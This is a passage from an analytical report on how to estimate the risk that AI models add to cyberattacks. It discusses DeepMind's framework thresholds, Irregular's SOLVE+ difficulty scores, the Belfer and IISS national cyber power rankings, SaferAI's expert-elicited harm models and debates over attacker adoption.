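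The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is now only of historical interest, but DeepMind has continued to use the method. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes asking experts how much each phase of more than ten major attacks would cost, then estimating how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one of 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of what appear to be the same 12, but it solved none of 13 newer challenges from beginning to end.

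Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not its critical level. A model reaches the critical level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind's summary of the results gives the challenge scores but doesn't estimate how much money an attacker would save, so outsiders cannot check how DeepMind got from the scores to its decision.

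### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE+

A model's success at a stage means more if the stage is hard for people. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score that difficulty. Test designers divide a scenario into steps and score each step from 0 to 10 on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering (deceiving people). They also give the whole scenario one score for planning and coordination. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve tasks that score below 4, an experienced researcher those below 7, and an expert those below 9.

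If the five capability scores for a step are *c₁* to *c₅*, the score for the step is:

ln(e^*c₁* + e^*c₂* + e^*c₃* + e^*c₄* + e^*c₅* − 4)

Subtracting 4 gives a step with five zeros a score of zero. A step's score depends mostly on its hardest capability. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2 overall, while one that scores 3.0 for both scores 3.7. Irregular combines the steps with the same kind of formula, then adds a fifth of the planning score.

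Irregular applied the system to a ten-step exercise that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, so a newcomer should be able to do any one step on its own. The whole scenario scored 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. The planning score of 4.2 contributed about 0.8 of that total, and the rest came from combining the steps.

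These numbers are structured judgements. Irregular's staff choose the scores using written descriptions of each level, and colleagues review them before anyone tests a model. The number five, by which the planning score is divided, is also Irregular's current best estimate.

A total of 5.4 doesn't give anyone's probability of success, and very different operations can have similar totals. Ten steps that each score 3.0 come to about 5.3 before planning, the same as a single step that scores 5.3. A patient newcomer might complete the ten easy steps but be unable to do the harder one. The step scores are therefore more useful than the total, and Irregular reports both. How difficult a step is for humans may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI, as the uneven results on FrontierCyber suggested.

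Irregular suggests using the scores to estimate uplift, the difference between what people can do alone and what they can do with a model. If a model completes a step that normally requires an expert, a newcomer gains an ability. A state service that already employs such experts mostly saves time, which the score does not measure. An analyst therefore has to know how capable the attacker was before it had the model.

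### What national cyber power indices can show

The best-known public comparisons of states are the National Cyber Power Index, from Harvard University's Belfer Center, and *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. The index, published in 2020 and updated in 2022, ranks 30 countries. The IISS report compares 15.

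For its 2022 ranking, the Belfer Center multiplied each country's intent score by its capability score for each of eight national objectives, then averaged the results. The objectives include destroying an adversary's infrastructure, but also building a technology industry and shaping international rules. A country can therefore rank highly without being especially good at breaking into networks.

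Multiplying by intent can also lower the scores of secretive states. Suppose a state has an offensive capability of 0.9 but publishes so little about its plans that analysts rate its intent at 0.2. Its score for the offensive objective is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A state rated 0.5 on both would score 0.25, although it is less capable.

The IISS relies on expert assessment instead of a formula. It describes each country in seven categories, including cyber intelligence and offensive capability, and places the country in one of three tiers. The United States was the only country in the first tier.

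The two institutions disagree about some countries. The Belfer Center's 2020 index included Japan in its top ten but not Israel. The IISS put Israel in its second tier, with Britain, China and Russia, and Japan in its third. Japan has a large technology industry and publishes a lot about its policies, which helps in an index of broad national power. Israel publishes much less about its offensive programmes, but experts can consider its reputation and known operations. I would trust the IISS tiers more on offensive capability, even though readers cannot recalculate them.

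Public indicators such as military cyber staffing, published strategies and the strength of the technology industry show whether a state has the people and institutions to run large operations. They give almost no information about its stock of zero-days, its existing access to foreign networks or any AI models it has kept secret. Counts of attacks attributed to a state overrepresent careless attackers, as counts of detected zero-days do. Public indicators can also underrate governments that buy their tools, as NSO Group's customers did.

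An index is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging which states could mount an operation at the upper levels of RAND's scale. It can't show whether a particular state could get past a given defence, and a low rank is weak evidence that a state has no secret programme.

### Models that estimate yearly harm

Risk models combine information about the attacker with a measure of AI capability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cyber benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack alone. Researchers therefore have to ask experts to estimate how scores relate to threats.

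The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected harm per year as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

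The team estimates the chance of success by dividing an attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It asks for the chance that each tactic succeeds if the previous one did, then multiplies the answers. This is better than assuming that the tactics are independent, though it still treats each one as either a complete success or a complete failure.

The inputs vary a great deal in quality:

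| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Public threat reports, case studies and official data, with one expert reviewing each model |
| AI capability | The hardest task a model can solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities |
| Effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms | Nine human experts |
| Effect of AI on the other eight types of attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitating five cybersecurity experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values |
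| Range of possible results | Thousands of combinations drawn at random from the estimates |

The nine human experts took part in a Delphi study. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and revised their estimates separately. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the team used an AI model for the rest.

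For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates were 70% lower on each of attackers, attempts and damage, their estimate of total harm would be less than 3% of the human one. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

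The estimates suggest that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by top state services. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, which lowered the averages. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI hindered state spies, especially as Anthropic reported GTG-1002's espionage campaign at about the same time.

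The evidence is weakest for the most capable attackers. Their methods are largely secret, nobody can run a realistic trial with a top state service, and an AI model supplied the estimates of how much AI would help them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they don't account for any improvement in defences.

A risk model is also limited by its benchmarks. The highest AI capability level in these models is solving every task they use from Cybench and BountyBench. Claude Mythos Preview had already saturated Cybench by April 2026, so any estimate that depends on Cybench would be the same for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, however different the two are in practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, warns that poor elicitation would make the estimates too low in all the risk models at once, so averaging them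 would not correct the error. It proposes publishing predictions before trials that compare people working with and without AI, then checking the predictions against the results.

### Whether attackers adopt a capability

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that most cyber tests of AI omit much of what determines risk. A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but not how often attackers will use that ability or how much damage they will do. How often they use it depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are and whether AI lets them do anything new.

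Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing emails by late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden fall after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that attackers were probably not limited by their ability to write emails. They add that scammers may not even want better writing, since an obviously suspicious email can help them find the most gullible victims.

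However, the phishing figures do not show how many emails AI wrote, and attackers may have been adopting AI gradually. Several state-aligned groups have since adopted ARTEX within months of its release, so slow adoption in 2023 is a poor guide to how quickly attackers will adopt agents that can carry out most of an intrusion.

SaferAI's models, which Swanda co-authored, are a direct attempt to answer the objection by including the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do. Including these quantities makes the estimate more relevant to harm but also less certain, because the human experts disagreed about them most.

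I think defenders still need capability tests, which measure what is possible rather than what attackers have adopted. Evidence of adoption arrives only after attacks have begun, and mostly from attackers who get caught. A ministry protecting secrets from a foreign service cannot wait for that evidence, and may need to prepare for an attack that the service is able to carry out but has not yet tried. For an insurer predicting next year's losses, though, Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that a capability score is not enough.

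The tool in the five-stage example made an attack nine times as likely to succeed. If 5% of attackers adopt it and all attackers otherwise cause equal harm, total harm rises by 40%. If that 5% already caused half of the harm, the total becomes five times as large. Estimating total harm therefore requires knowing which attackers have the tool, which is very hard to find out for private tools.
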